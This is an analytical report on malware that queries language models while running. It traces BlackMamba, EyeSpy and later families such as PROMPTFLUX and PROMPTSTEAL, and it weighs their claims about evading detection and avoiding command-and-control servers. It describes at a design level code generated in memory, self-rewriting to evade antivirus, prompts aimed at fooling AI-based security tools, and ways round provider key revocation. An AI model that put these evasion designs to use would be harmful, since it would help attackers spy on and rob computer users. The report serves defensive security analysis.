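# How Jeff Sims's BlackMamba held up against later malware that queries language models

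## What did BlackMamba do, and what did Sims claim for it?

BlackMamba is a demonstration keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types. Jeff Sims published it in March 2023, when he was principal security engineer at HYAS, a Canadian security company. The program arrives on a computer without the code that does the recording. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes that code each time the program runs. Sims offered BlackMamba as a preview of what attackers would do next, and in *The Apex Adversary* (2025) he compares it with LameHug, malware from the same year.

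In November 2025, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) relayed a Google report that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malware scripts aimed at Ukrainian entities. "Using AI to write malware" can mean two things. A programmer can get help from a chatbot beforehand, in which case the finished malware contains no AI. Or the malware can query a language model while it is running, which is a run-time query. Most of what made BlackMamba interesting depends on its use of run-time queries.

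Malware like BlackMamba has a loader and a payload. The loader is the fixed program that arrives on the victim's machine and obtains or starts the payload, which does the harm. BlackMamba's payload records keystrokes. Attackers usually also run a command-and-control server, which sends instructions or code to infected computers and often receives stolen data. Sending stolen data out of the victim's machine, by any route, is called exfiltration. A program that queries a hosted model does so through an API, the interface that a provider offers to software, and must present an API key, a credential that the provider can revoke.

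The oldest way to detect malware is the static signature, a known pattern in a file that security software can recognise without running the malware. Attackers responded with polymorphic malware, whose code changes between copies or runs while its function stays the same, so a pattern taken from one copy doesn't match the next. Behavioural detection looks at what malware does when it runs, so rewriting the code helps attackers much less. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches what programs do on a computer and raises alerts or blocks them.

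BlackMamba was a proof of concept, meant to show that a technique works rather than to attack anyone. Proofs of concept, malware observed in use against real victims, and samples that researchers find only in a malware repository or a test each carry different weight as evidence.

### How the program worked

HYAS (2023) announced the project on 7 March 2023 with a blog post and a white paper, *BlackMamba AI-Synthesized, Polymorphic Keylogger with On-the-Fly Program Modification*. The loader is a harmless-looking standalone executable. Sims wrote it in Python and packaged it with an open-source tool so that a victim would not need Python installed. He left delivery to ordinary methods, such as links in email.

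When someone opens the loader, it sends OpenAI's API a prompt requesting keylogging code. The API returns the code as text, which the loader runs in memory, inside its own process, without saving it to disk. The malware then sends the captured keystrokes as messages to a Microsoft Teams channel that the attacker controls. The loader sends the prompt again on each later launch and gets a differently written keylogger.

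Sims designed BlackMamba so that the file on disk contains no keylogger for a static signature to match. Its outgoing traffic goes to OpenAI and Microsoft, reputable addresses that many companies' computers already contact. Press reports mostly called it ChatGPT malware, which is slightly imprecise because the program used OpenAI's developer interface, not the chat website. Hackread's *Researcher create polymorphic Blackmamba malware with ChatGPT* identifies the model as text-davinci-003.

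Sims credits two of the ideas behind BlackMamba to Thanh and Zelinka (2019), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence in Malware as Next-Generation Threats*, whose topics include intelligent evasion and autonomous malware. One was to drop the command-and-control channel by automating malware enough that it could act without instructions and return its data through some innocent-looking service. The other was to have generative AI produce new variants of the code, so that detection algorithms would not recognise them. The ideas fit together because once a model supplies the code, the attacker no longer needs a server to supply it. Sims had also read *The Emerging Threat of Ai-driven Cyber Attacks*, a review of the wider field by Guembe, Azeta and colleagues (2022).

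The run-time query also had a recent precedent. On 17 January 2023, Shimony and Tsarfati's *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* described malware that periodically queries ChatGPT from the victim's machine for new malicious modules. Both worked at the security company CyberArk, and their proof of concept took weeks to build, according to ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*.

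The CyberArk design kept the command-and-control server and used it to check the generated code. Shimony and Tsarfati pointed out that a chatbot can write code but cannot test it, so the attacker has to make sure the code works. In their example, the server orders the malware to encrypt files. The malware gets an encryption function from ChatGPT, tries it on a test file and sends the result back, and the server attempts to decrypt it. If that succeeds, the server tells the malware to go ahead; otherwise the malware requests new code and the cycle repeats. Sims removed the server and, with it, this outside check. CSO Online, which compared the two projects in June 2023, described CyberArk's as a template for many kinds of malware, including ransomware, whereas BlackMamba was only a keylogger.

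The missing check shows in the difficulties Sims recorded in his white paper. The generated code often failed, mostly by hanging, meaning that it stopped making progress without crashing. A hung program may give no error to act on. Sims's crude remedy was to have the program generate the code again if no data went out. This could detect whether the keylogger produced any output, but gave little indication of whether that output was right.

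Sims also had to constrain the prompts tightly to get usable code, and he had to pack libraries, the ready-made modules that Python programs rely on, into the loader in advance because they might not be on a victim's machine. So the model had less freedom than the phrase "AI-synthesized malware" suggests. It received much the same instructions and had the same libraries each time, and only the way it wrote the code varied. Sims acknowledged to CSO Online that the polymorphism was limited by the prompt writer's creativity and the quality of the model's training data.

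### Four claims

Sims's white paper, together with the blog post and his interviews, makes four claims that later malware can bear out or contradict.

1. Malware will obtain its malicious code from a reputable model's API. This is a forecast more than a finding. In VPNOverview's *AI-generated malware represent a new breed of cyber threats*, Sims called BlackMamba a shift in malware design and pictured programs that carry many of their abilities as "benign text prompts", to be turned into code only when needed.
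2. Regeneration makes the payload truly polymorphic. Each run produces a newly written keylogger, so no two runs need share the same malicious code.
3. The attacker needs no command-and-control server to deliver or verify the payload. The model's API does the delivering, and the program itself decides whether to try again.
4. EDR does not stop it. Sims ran BlackMamba many times against one product, which he called industry-leading and did not name, and reported zero alerts or detections.

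The word "truly" in the second claim was already in dispute. A month before BlackMamba appeared, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote about CyberArk's project in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023). He objected that polymorphic malware rewrites itself, whereas this kind depends on a third party's service for its new code. His point about the mechanism is fair, and it matters in practice because the third party can refuse. But BlackMamba's payload is polymorphic if the term only requires that the code change between runs while its function stays the same.

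The loader is not polymorphic, since it is the same file every time. HYAS's blog post, which CISO2CISO's *New Threats Emerging* reprints, applies "truly polymorphic" only to the malicious component.

The claim about servers covers only handing out and checking code. BlackMamba needs no server for that, but it still sends the stolen keystrokes to a channel the attacker controls.

The EDR test covered a single product with unstated settings, and Field Effect's *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity* asks whether anyone had tried the original hand-written keylogger against it.

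### From the white paper to the headlines

Some of the exaggeration about BlackMamba began at HYAS. In its blog post, the company called such malware "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions", now the best-known phrase about BlackMamba. The phrase does not appear in the white paper, and the evidence for it was the test against one product.

*AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) appeared in Dark Reading a day after the release. Its title generalizes from the single product tested to EDR as a whole. The article also applied "truly polymorphic" to the whole attack rather than only to the malicious component. But it weakened the test result, reporting that the runs "often" produced zero alerts, although HYAS had mentioned no exceptions. Goldman (2023), in *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection*, stayed closer to the source,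 reporting that one product had repeatedly failed to detect the program. Goldman also connected BlackMamba to CyberArk's earlier warning, which much of the excited coverage overlooked.

Other outlets made stronger claims. Hackread wrote that the method made the malware "undetectable by EDRs". It also wrote that the program modified itself by examining the user's input, but the variation came from the model's replies. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques* described ChatGPT-made polymorphic malware in general as almost impossible to catch with EDR.

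The worst error came a month after the release, when *Malicious Keylogger Malware Made Using ChatGPT* (Cross, 2023) said that the keylogger had "recently carried out malicious attacks" and was spreading through email scams. HYAS had released a proof of concept, and its blog post mentioned email only as a way an attacker could distribute such a program. HYAS still reproduced the article's opening, including the false statement, in its own newsroom.

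### EyeSpy

Sims's follow-up, EyeSpy, appeared on 2 August 2023. For BlackMamba, he had decided in advance what to steal, and the model only wrote the code to do it. In EyeSpy, the model was also meant to choose targets and actions. Sims told VPNOverview that EyeSpy was "a whole different animal" and that the two programs shared only GPT-generated polymorphism.

HYAS's *EyeSpy* (2023), the paper that accompanied the release, describes the mechanism. EyeSpy first gets code from OpenAI's API to list the programs running on the computer. It then gives the model that list and short descriptions of three spying behaviours (capturing the screen, the clipboard or the microphone), and the model pairs programs with behaviours. EyeSpy then waits for the user to switch to one of the chosen programs. In HYAS's video demonstration, the program is Zoom, the video-calling software, and EyeSpy requests code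 to record from the microphone, then compiles and runs it in memory.

If the code does not compile or stops with an error, EyeSpy sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version, repeating this until the code runs. This is a clear improvement on BlackMamba, which could only start again, because the error message helps the model correct the code. It is less clear that this would help when a program hangs, which was BlackMamba's most common problem, since a hung program may never produce an error to send.

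In the demonstration, the model did choose what to do, but only from three options that HYAS had written. The paper also describes a version in which the model would write its own list of malicious behaviours to suit the machine. HYAS used the fixed list for EyeSpy and noted that letting the model write its own would make the results harder to predict.

HYAS also relied on argument for its claims about evasion. It reasoned that code which exists only in memory and changes with every run must be hard to detect, but it reported no test against any security product. For BlackMamba, it had reported a test against one unnamed product. HYAS withheld some elements on ethical grounds and described the program as not fully weaponised. It expected real attackers to add the more alarming abilities in the paper, such as generating new means of exfiltration or revising an attack until it gets past a particular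 defence.

HYAS's publicity gave these distinctions less attention. In its press release, HYAS called EyeSpy "fully autonomous" and listed seven capabilities, including selecting its intended victim independently and repeating the attack until it achieved the attacker's goals. But the demonstration starts with EyeSpy already running on a computer, where the model selects a program to spy on. HYAS also wrote in its blog post, *Introducing EyeSpy*, that the malware chooses its targets and attack strategy, though it repeated that the program was not production-ready.

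Not everyone in the industry saw this as a new kind of threat. Kosinski's *Defend against AI malware* quotes Ruben Boonen, who leads a development team in IBM's X-Force security group, as saying he had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it.

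## Which later malware queries a language model, and how closely does it match?

Sims had forecast malware that queries a language model while running, and security companies have reported a modest number of such programs since 2025. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at the security group Cisco Talos, had expected a boom after the first one was found in a real attack. About a year later, he could find only about nine named families of AI-integrated malware, a few of them research demonstrations, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

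The programs differ most in what the model sends back. BlackMamba received the code for a complete keylogger. Some later programs also receive code, but others receive only a short command, a position on a screen or a yes-or-no answer.

### Programs for which the model writes code

HONESTCUE's mechanism is the most similar to BlackMamba's. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in September 2025 and described it the following February in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The program sends a fixed prompt to the API of Google's Gemini model and receives C# source code. It compiles that code with a standard component of Microsoft's .NET framework and runs the result in memory, so the generated code leaves no file on the disk.

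BlackMamba did much the same as HONESTCUE, using Python. EyeSpy is even closer because it also compiled model-written code in memory before running it. But Google mentions neither program, and no source shows that HONESTCUE's developer borrowed from Sims. Compiling code in memory is an ordinary .NET feature that any developer could have found independently.

HONESTCUE's generated code does less than BlackMamba's. Gemini writes only a small program that downloads and starts another piece of malware, which the attacker keeps, already finished, on ordinary file hosts such as Discord's. A new reply from Gemini can therefore change the downloader but not the malware that does the harm.

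The smaller request helps the attacker because plenty of legitimate software also downloads a file and opens it. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the prompt malicious out of context. HONESTCUE therefore fits Sims's phrase "benign text prompts" better than BlackMamba did.

Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. A single user had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a site that checks files against many antivirus products, and the samples showed small, incremental changes. One prompt was just a request for a program that prints a greeting.

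Google's accounts of HONESTCUE are not quite consistent. In one sentence, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE as requesting ways to disguise VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. Google had earlier reported this about a different program, PROMPTFLUX. The February account is more likely to be right because it rests on a detailed examination and includes sample prompts.

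MalTerminal is closer to BlackMamba in one respect, because a language model writes its harmful code. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented it in *LABScon25 Replay* as "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware". According to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*, the operator picks a type of attack, and OpenAI's GPT-4 returns code for either ransomware or a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker so that the attacker can type commands on it. Because the operator chooses the attack, MalTerminal looks more like a tool for producing attacks than like malware that acts alone on a victim's computer.

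MalTerminal calls a since-deprecated OpenAI interface, which suggests that it dates from before November 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week after HYAS published BlackMamba, so MalTerminal almost certainly came later. The description "earliest known" is right only if published demonstrations such as Sims's and CyberArk's don't count.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal. It may have been a proof of concept or a tool for a red team, a group that tests an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission. eSecurity Planet took the sample as a sign that adversaries were already experimenting "in real-world contexts", but a program with no known victim is not enough evidence for that claim.

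In PromptLock, the model writes more of the attack. The security company ESET discovered this ransomware in August 2025, and it turned out to be an academic proof of concept. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes how a model generates scripts while the program runs, and PromptLock executes them to explore the victim's files, exfiltrate data and encrypt what it finds, on both Windows and Linux.

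Unlike BlackMamba, PromptLock used a local model, which removes the dependence on a third party that Hutchins had pointed out. But language models are large and need a capable machine. In March 2026 Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, still saw attackers having serious difficulty getting local models to work in a victim's environment.

PROMPTFLUX uses the model to change the loader. Google identified it in early June 2025 as an experimental dropper, a program that installs other malware. It opens a decoy installer to avoid suspicion and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Unusually, it also prompts Gemini to rewrite its own VBScript source so that antivirus software will not recognise it. It is designed to save the new version where Windows will start it automatically. One variant prompts Gemini to rewrite the entire source every hour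 but preserve the rewriting function, so that each version can produce the next.

Replacing its own script would take PROMPTFLUX further than BlackMamba, whose loader never changed, but PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. In one version that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the developer had switched off the function that replaces the script, and the program only wrote Gemini's replies to a log. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and it disabled the assets associated with the activity. Nobody has tied the program to a particular group, although its file names resemble those used by financially motivated criminals.

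### Programs that use a model for other work

The first use that Google observed against real victims involves much less code. In June 2025, Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using new malware against Ukraine. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, while CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG and linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025.

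PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator and guides the user through making pictures. In the background, it queries Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that anyone can download and run. It reaches the model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. It sends one fixed prompt for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another for commands that copy documents from the user's folders into one place. The model returns one-line commands, which PROMPTSTEAL runs without checking. It then sends the results to the attacker's server.

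PROMPTSTEAL outwardly resembles BlackMamba in some ways. Both are Python programs packaged as standalone files, and both run whatever a hosted model returns. But the attackers could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands into the program, because its task is the same every time. The model may word a command differently from run to run, but the surrounding program stays the same, so the malware would be polymorphic only in a very loose sense. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found newer samples with added obfuscation, meaning code disguised to hinder analysis, which suggests that APT28 did not rely on the model alone to hide its malware.

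QUIETVAULT, which Google also lists as observed in operations, steals access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to store and share code. It then prompts any AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets, and uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository. The attacker doesn't need an API key or a dedicated server for this. The model helps find more secrets, but it does not write the malware, and QUIETVAULT can steal the tokens without it.

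PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by ESET, uses Gemini to operate the phone. The malware sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and a goal. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or swipe, and its coordinates, and the malware simulates the gesture. The first public reports described only one use, pinning the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the malware adds the goal separately from its main prompt, so the developers probably intended it for other tasks too.

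The model has a clearer purpose in PROMPTSPY than in PROMPTSTEAL, because screens differ between phones and a fixed list of coordinates would fail on many of them. PROMPTSPY still relies on a command-and-control server, through which the attacker can also replace the Gemini API key. Google disabled the assets behind the malware and found no apps containing it in its Play store.

CLOSEDQUORUM comes nearest to Sims's idea of malware that needs no instructions from a server. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes a Windows program that aims to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Once on a machine, it asks up to four hosted models in turn (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) what to do next, and takes the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's answer breaks ties. If all the models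 fail to answer, the program waits and tries again. Because it uses several providers, the attack can continue if one refuses a request or has an outage.

The models in CLOSEDQUORUM choose from a short, fixed list, as EyeSpy's model did. They can have the program steal data, inject code into another program or set itself up to survive a restart. A fourth option, "move", was not implemented in the sample that Talos analysed. The models therefore direct the attack, but mostly with abilities that the developer supplied. The injection option may be an exception, because Decipher describes it as generating malicious code but doesn't specify whether a model writes that code.

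Talos traced the developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums, dating back to 2025, but could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public build contains placeholder API keys, so Fetterman could work out the voting process from the code but never saw the whole program run.

In March 2026, Unit 42 published two cases it had found by searching open sources. One is a working infostealer, a program that collects data such as browser cookies and system details. It queries OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for four things. Two replies each name a technique for hiding, which the program records but never applies. The third sets a pause of one to five seconds, and the fourth is a harmless-sounding message that the program attaches to the stolen data to no useful effect. Unit 42 called this "AI theater". The program was set to send the data to an address on the computer it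 ran on, which may mean it was only a test.

The other case is a dropper for Sliver, an open-source tool that red teams use to control computers remotely. Before starting Sliver, the dropper sends GPT-4 a description of the computer and prompts it to decide whether it is safe to proceed. GPT-4 returns a yes or no, with a confidence score and a reason. In one logged run, the answer was no because monitoring software was present. Malware authors usually make this check with fixed lists. Unit 42 thought a model might judge more accurately, and that without a list to read, defenders might not learn what the malware authors were trying to avoid.

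Two other findings from Cisco Talos show attackers using AI to manage attacks. Cisco Talos' *Intelligence Center* describes VOLTA, an infostealer that uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026), published in October, describes an AI-integrated command-and-control framework that Talos observed in the wild. Such a framework can use AI without the malware on a victim's machine querying a model.

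### How the programs compare

| Malware | Output of the model | Malicious code generated at run time? | Code varies between runs? | Attacker server still used? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | Keylogger in Python | Yes | Yes, but the loader is fixed | No; data goes to a Teams channel | Proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Downloader in C# | Yes, but not the final malware | The downloader can | Final malware comes from file hosts such as Discord's | Probably a proof of concept |
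| MalTerminal | Ransomware or reverse-shell code | Yes | It can | A reverse shell connects to the attacker | No known deployment |
| PromptLock | Scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting | Yes | It can | Not established | Academic proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewritten copy of its own script | Yes, by design | Intended, but unfinished | None reported | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL / LAMEHUG | One-line Windows commands | Commands only | The wording can | Yes | Observed in operations |
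| QUIETVAULT | Results of a search for secrets | No | No | No; data goes to GitHub | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSPY | Screen gestures and coordinates | No | No | Yes | Not found on Google Play |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Choice of next action | Unclear | Unclear | No dedicated server needed | No confirmed use |
| Unit 42's infostealer | Technique names, a delay, a message | No | No | Yes, set to a test address | No known victims |
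| Unit 42's dropper | Yes or no | No | No | Yes, through Sliver | No known victims |

As Sims predicted, malware used in real attacks now queries language models at run time, but it does not have them write new payloads. The programs whose models write substantial malicious code are demonstrations, unfinished work or samples with no known victim. In PROMPTSTEAL, the best-documented operational case, the model supplies short commands.

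In November 2025, Google announced that attackers were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five programs in the announcement but marked only PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL as observed in operations. FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security tools, but it does not use a model to write its code.

Older data from customers' computers also support this. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had turned up on those computers, and it describes none of the 12 as querying a language model at run time. The data end in June 2025, just before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG.

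APT28 has not explained why it requests simple commands, but reliability may be part of the reason. A model is more likely to get a one-line command right than a whole keylogger, and Sims's generated keyloggers often hung. A group that runs a model's output unchecked on a victim's machine therefore has good reason to keep its requests simple.

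## Did the design evade detection and remove the attacker's server?

### HYAS's test and the replies to it

Sims bases his claim that EDR does not stop BlackMamba on test runs against one unnamed product, which raised no alerts. HYAS did not publish the number of runs or the product's settings, so nobody else can repeat the test. If HYAS's account is accurate, at least one product, in at least one configuration, missed a working keylogger, though the rewritten code may not have been the reason.

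To test whether rewriting the code helped BlackMamba evade detection, Sims would have needed to run the same keylogger with fixed code on the same machine against the same product. If the product had caught the fixed version and missed the rewritten one, the rewriting would be the likely explanation. If it had missed both, it was probably bad at detecting that kind of keylogger. HYAS reported no such comparison. Running BlackMamba many times is no substitute, because a product that can't recognise a keylogging technique will miss it however often the code changes.

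Field Effect's co-founder, who had worked for a Canadian intelligence agency, listed other possible reasons for the lack of an alert. Some EDR products switch off certain functions when they detect a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. Trial versions and cheaper licences may lack features. A product may also apply less scrutiny to a program that the user starts deliberately than to one that arrives through an attack. And many products send their records to a central system, where analysts look for anomalies, so a product may have recorded the activity without raising an alert on the computer. The co-founder suspected that the product either did not recognise the keylogging technique or lacked something it needed, such as updates or a full licence, but admitted having no evidence for this.

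On 16 March 2023, nine days after HYAS's release, SentinelOne (2023) published a video in which its own product detected and stopped a "BlackMamba-style" program. SentinelOne's staff had ChatGPT write code that recorded keystrokes and deleted Windows' shadow copies, the backup snapshots that ransomware often destroys. They then copied the code into a file by hand and packaged it. The program did not query a model, and its code was the same at every launch. Deleting shadow copies is also a well-known warning sign and could have triggered the detection on its own. SentinelOne therefore tested a different program from BlackMamba, which HYAS had tested without a control.

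HYAS had a commercial reason to present existing defences as inadequate. Field Effect and SentinelOne sell such defences, so they had a reason to present them as sufficient. None of the critics reported running BlackMamba.

### Why rewriting the code hides only part of the attack

A static signature can be a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a whole file, or a byte pattern shared by several versions of a program. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a keylogger that a model has written from scratch will have a new one. It may not contain the old byte patterns either.

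A keylogger has to get keystrokes from the operating system, however its code is written. It can do this in only a limited number of ways, and Field Effect's co-founder argued that security companies know most of them. Once a product can detect one of these techniques in use, rewriting the code around it doesn't hide it, so BlackMamba's payload can be polymorphic, as Sims claimed, and still be easy to detect.

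EDR can also observe BlackMamba's traffic to OpenAI and Teams. Field Effect's co-founder thought that even basic EDR would detect network activity from a program without a publisher's digital signature, although contact with OpenAI would not prove an attack. That contact is probably a weaker clue now than in 2023, because much more ordinary software queries language models.

The critics also disputed that the techniques were new. SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* points out that attackers had long hidden their traffic among legitimate services such as Dropbox and Pastebin and kept malicious code in memory. Field Effect's co-founder traced polymorphic malware back to at least Conficker in 2009. Kevin Henson, who analyses malware at IBM, made the same point to Kosinski. Henson's colleague Ruben Boonen, whose work includes simulating attacks on IBM's clients, did not expect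 BlackMamba or EyeSpy to succeed in those simulations.

But an old technique can still work, and behavioural detection is difficult. Field Effect's co-founder acknowledged that legitimate programs sometimes use the same techniques as malware, that close monitoring can slow a computer down, and that attackers misuse tools built into Windows. The co-founder replied that polymorphism causes none of these problems. That is a good answer for BlackMamba, because few ordinary programs secretly record everything a person types.

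The argument is less convincing for HONESTCUE, whose downloader behaves like many installers, or for PROMPTSTEAL, whose commands a system administrator might type. When the behaviour looks ordinary, defenders depend more on recognising the code, so changing the code hinders detection more. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that HONESTCUE's use of AI was probably meant to undermine static analysis and traditional network-based detection.

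### Unit 42's study of 405 samples

In August 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published data from customers' computers. It had collected the hashes of 405 malware samples from the company's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, then searched for those hashes in records from computers running Cortex XDR, the company's EDR product.

Twelve of the 405 samples, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 had raised alerts. About 15 to 20 had appeared among files that customers' firewalls and computers forwarded for analysis. Unit 42 found no evidence that the remaining 97% or so had reached a customer. Many were proofs of concept, with test addresses and debugging messages that a real attacker would have removed. Others came from organisations testing their own defences, or were conventional malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

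The 12 samples belonged to five families:

| Family | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | A language model probably helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 links it to attackers' use of AI to write delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys infostealer | 1 | Arrived through an AI-enabled chain of infection |
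| Fake component of the security product 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight hashes, which is the number needed to reach 12.

Recipe Lister was the most widespread, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off about 9,600 alerts. Static detection missed it at first because it carried a valid digital signature, a technique unrelated to AI. Behavioural analysis flagged it because the signer was unusual and the file's contents were heavily compressed or encrypted.

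Unit 42 concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection" and that it changes how code is written, not how it executes. This is reasonable for FunkSec, whose developers seem to have used AI beforehand, but it does not hold for programs that make queries at run time, such as BlackMamba. The five families apparently make no such queries. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* notes that the fake security component's own behaviour did not depend on AI.

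The broad selection explains much of this. Unit 42 included any malware with AI in its workings, delivery or branding, even cryptocurrency miners that only had "ChatGPT" in their file names. The records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old at publication.

Another weakness of searching by hash is that it finds only exact copies. If PROMPTFLUX's self-rewriting worked, each new version would have a new hash and the search would miss it. BlackMamba's loader could match a known hash, but its payload never exists as a file. The search also starts from known malware, so it cannot count malware that nobody has found.

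The numbers are also small. A product that missed 22% of such samples would still catch 12 in a row about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 12 does not rule out a miss rate that high. Eight of the 12 are variants of one program. If we count the five families instead, a perfect score would be compatible even with a miss rate of 45%.

Unit 42's parent company sells the product that detected the malware. Still, Unit 42 checked for known samples separately from alerts, so it could have found one that ran without triggering an alert, and it found none. The study is decent evidence that ordinary defences were catching malware written with AI's help in early 2025, but it barely tests malware that queries language models at run time.

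### What took the server's place

BlackMamba delivers its payload without a command-and-control (C2) server, as Sims claimed. In a passage that Dark Reading quoted, HYAS described this more broadly as "eliminating C2 communication". But the attacker still needs an OpenAI account to supply the code and a Teams channel to receive the keystrokes. HYAS argued that the theft is hard to spot because Teams messages are encrypted and common in companies. That may be true, but OpenAI and Microsoft can still cut off the attacker's access.

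The attacker also loses some control. A command-and-control server can send new instructions to an infected computer, but BlackMamba's loader sends the same prompt at every launch, so the attacker has no way to request anything other than keystrokes.

This may be one reason PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTSPY kept their servers and HONESTCUE still relies on file hosting. Google Threat Intelligence Group found newer PROMPTSTEAL samples with a different command-and-control method, so APT28 was still developing that part of the malware.

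CLOSEDQUORUM has no dedicated command server, but it still has to send stolen data somewhere. According to *CLOSEDQUORUM* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web, it uses Discord, much as BlackMamba used Teams. Neely's *When command and control moves into model APIs* (2026) adds that the attacker must still get the program onto a computer and supply the credentials for the models.

Akamai, an internet services company, found malware that takes the opposite approach. The attacker keeps the command server and disguises traffic to it as requests to a language model's API, relying on such models' popularity only for cover.

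### Searching for keys and prompts

Malware that queries a hosted model often contains the API key and the prompt as fixed text, so defenders can search for them even when the payload changes every time.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro used this weakness to look for malware. They wrote rules that match the format of particular providers' keys, such as a fixed sequence of characters in OpenAI's, and applied them to a year of files on VirusTotal. More than 7,000 files matched, containing over 6,000 different keys. They also searched programs for text structured like a prompt and used a small language model to judge whether the prompt was malicious.

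Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes the 7,000 files as mostly non-malicious leaks, such as programs shared by developers who forgot to remove a key, so a key alone is poor evidence of an attack. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* reports that the researchers found MalTerminal by searching for malicious prompts and for files with several keys, which malware may carry as spares.

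The method covers only files that someone has uploaded to VirusTotal, and developers can hide the keys and prompts from it by encrypting them or having the program fetch them later. The model that evaluates the prompts might also miss harmless-looking ones such as HONESTCUE's.

### What happens when a provider revokes access

If OpenAI revokes BlackMamba's API key, the loader can no longer obtain a keylogger, and later launches do nothing harmful. The design therefore lets OpenAI disable the malware without access to the infected computers. A conventional keylogger carries its own code and can keep recording even if it loses its server.

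Google has used this power against several programs, disabling the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that Google DeepMind had strengthened Gemini and the classifiers that screen for misuse, so that the model could refuse to help with such attacks. Malware with a valid API key can therefore still fail if the model refuses its request.

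A provider can break malware without knowing that it exists. In late 2023, OpenAI shut down the interface that MalTerminal used, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. PROMPTFLUX's developer seems to have prepared for this sort of change by requesting the latest stable version of a Gemini model instead of a numbered one.

Revocation works only after somebody notices the abuse. Neely points out that requests may leave traces on a provider's systems, but that the public evidence on CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't establish what each provider can see. A provider also has to quickly distinguish attacks from legitimate security work.

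### How malware authors reduce the dependence

Malware can query language models with stolen API keys, as PROMPTSTEAL probably did. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in API access, in which thieves exploited default passwords and other weaknesses in open-source AI tools to collect their users' keys. By November, the group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reported that such thefts had left victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands. Mascellino's *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (2026) reported that NIK C2, the attack framework that Cisco Talos found in use, can fall back on its victims' own OpenAI keys. Revoking a stolen key stops the malware from using it, but also cuts off the legitimate owner, and the attacker may have other keys.

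Attackers can also open accounts faster than providers close them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that had tried to use a script that automatically registers premium accounts and completes the checks meant to keep bots out. Another group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single address, which can hide an individual user's pattern of requests from a provider. Google proposed that providers look for network traces of the pooling services.

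PROMPTSPY's Gemini key can be replaced, which also makes revocation less effective, but only because its developers kept a server to deliver new keys. This doesn't help an attacker who wants to follow Sims's design, which removes that server. CLOSEDQUORUM spreads the risk of revocation across several providers without a server, though each provider has its own controls.

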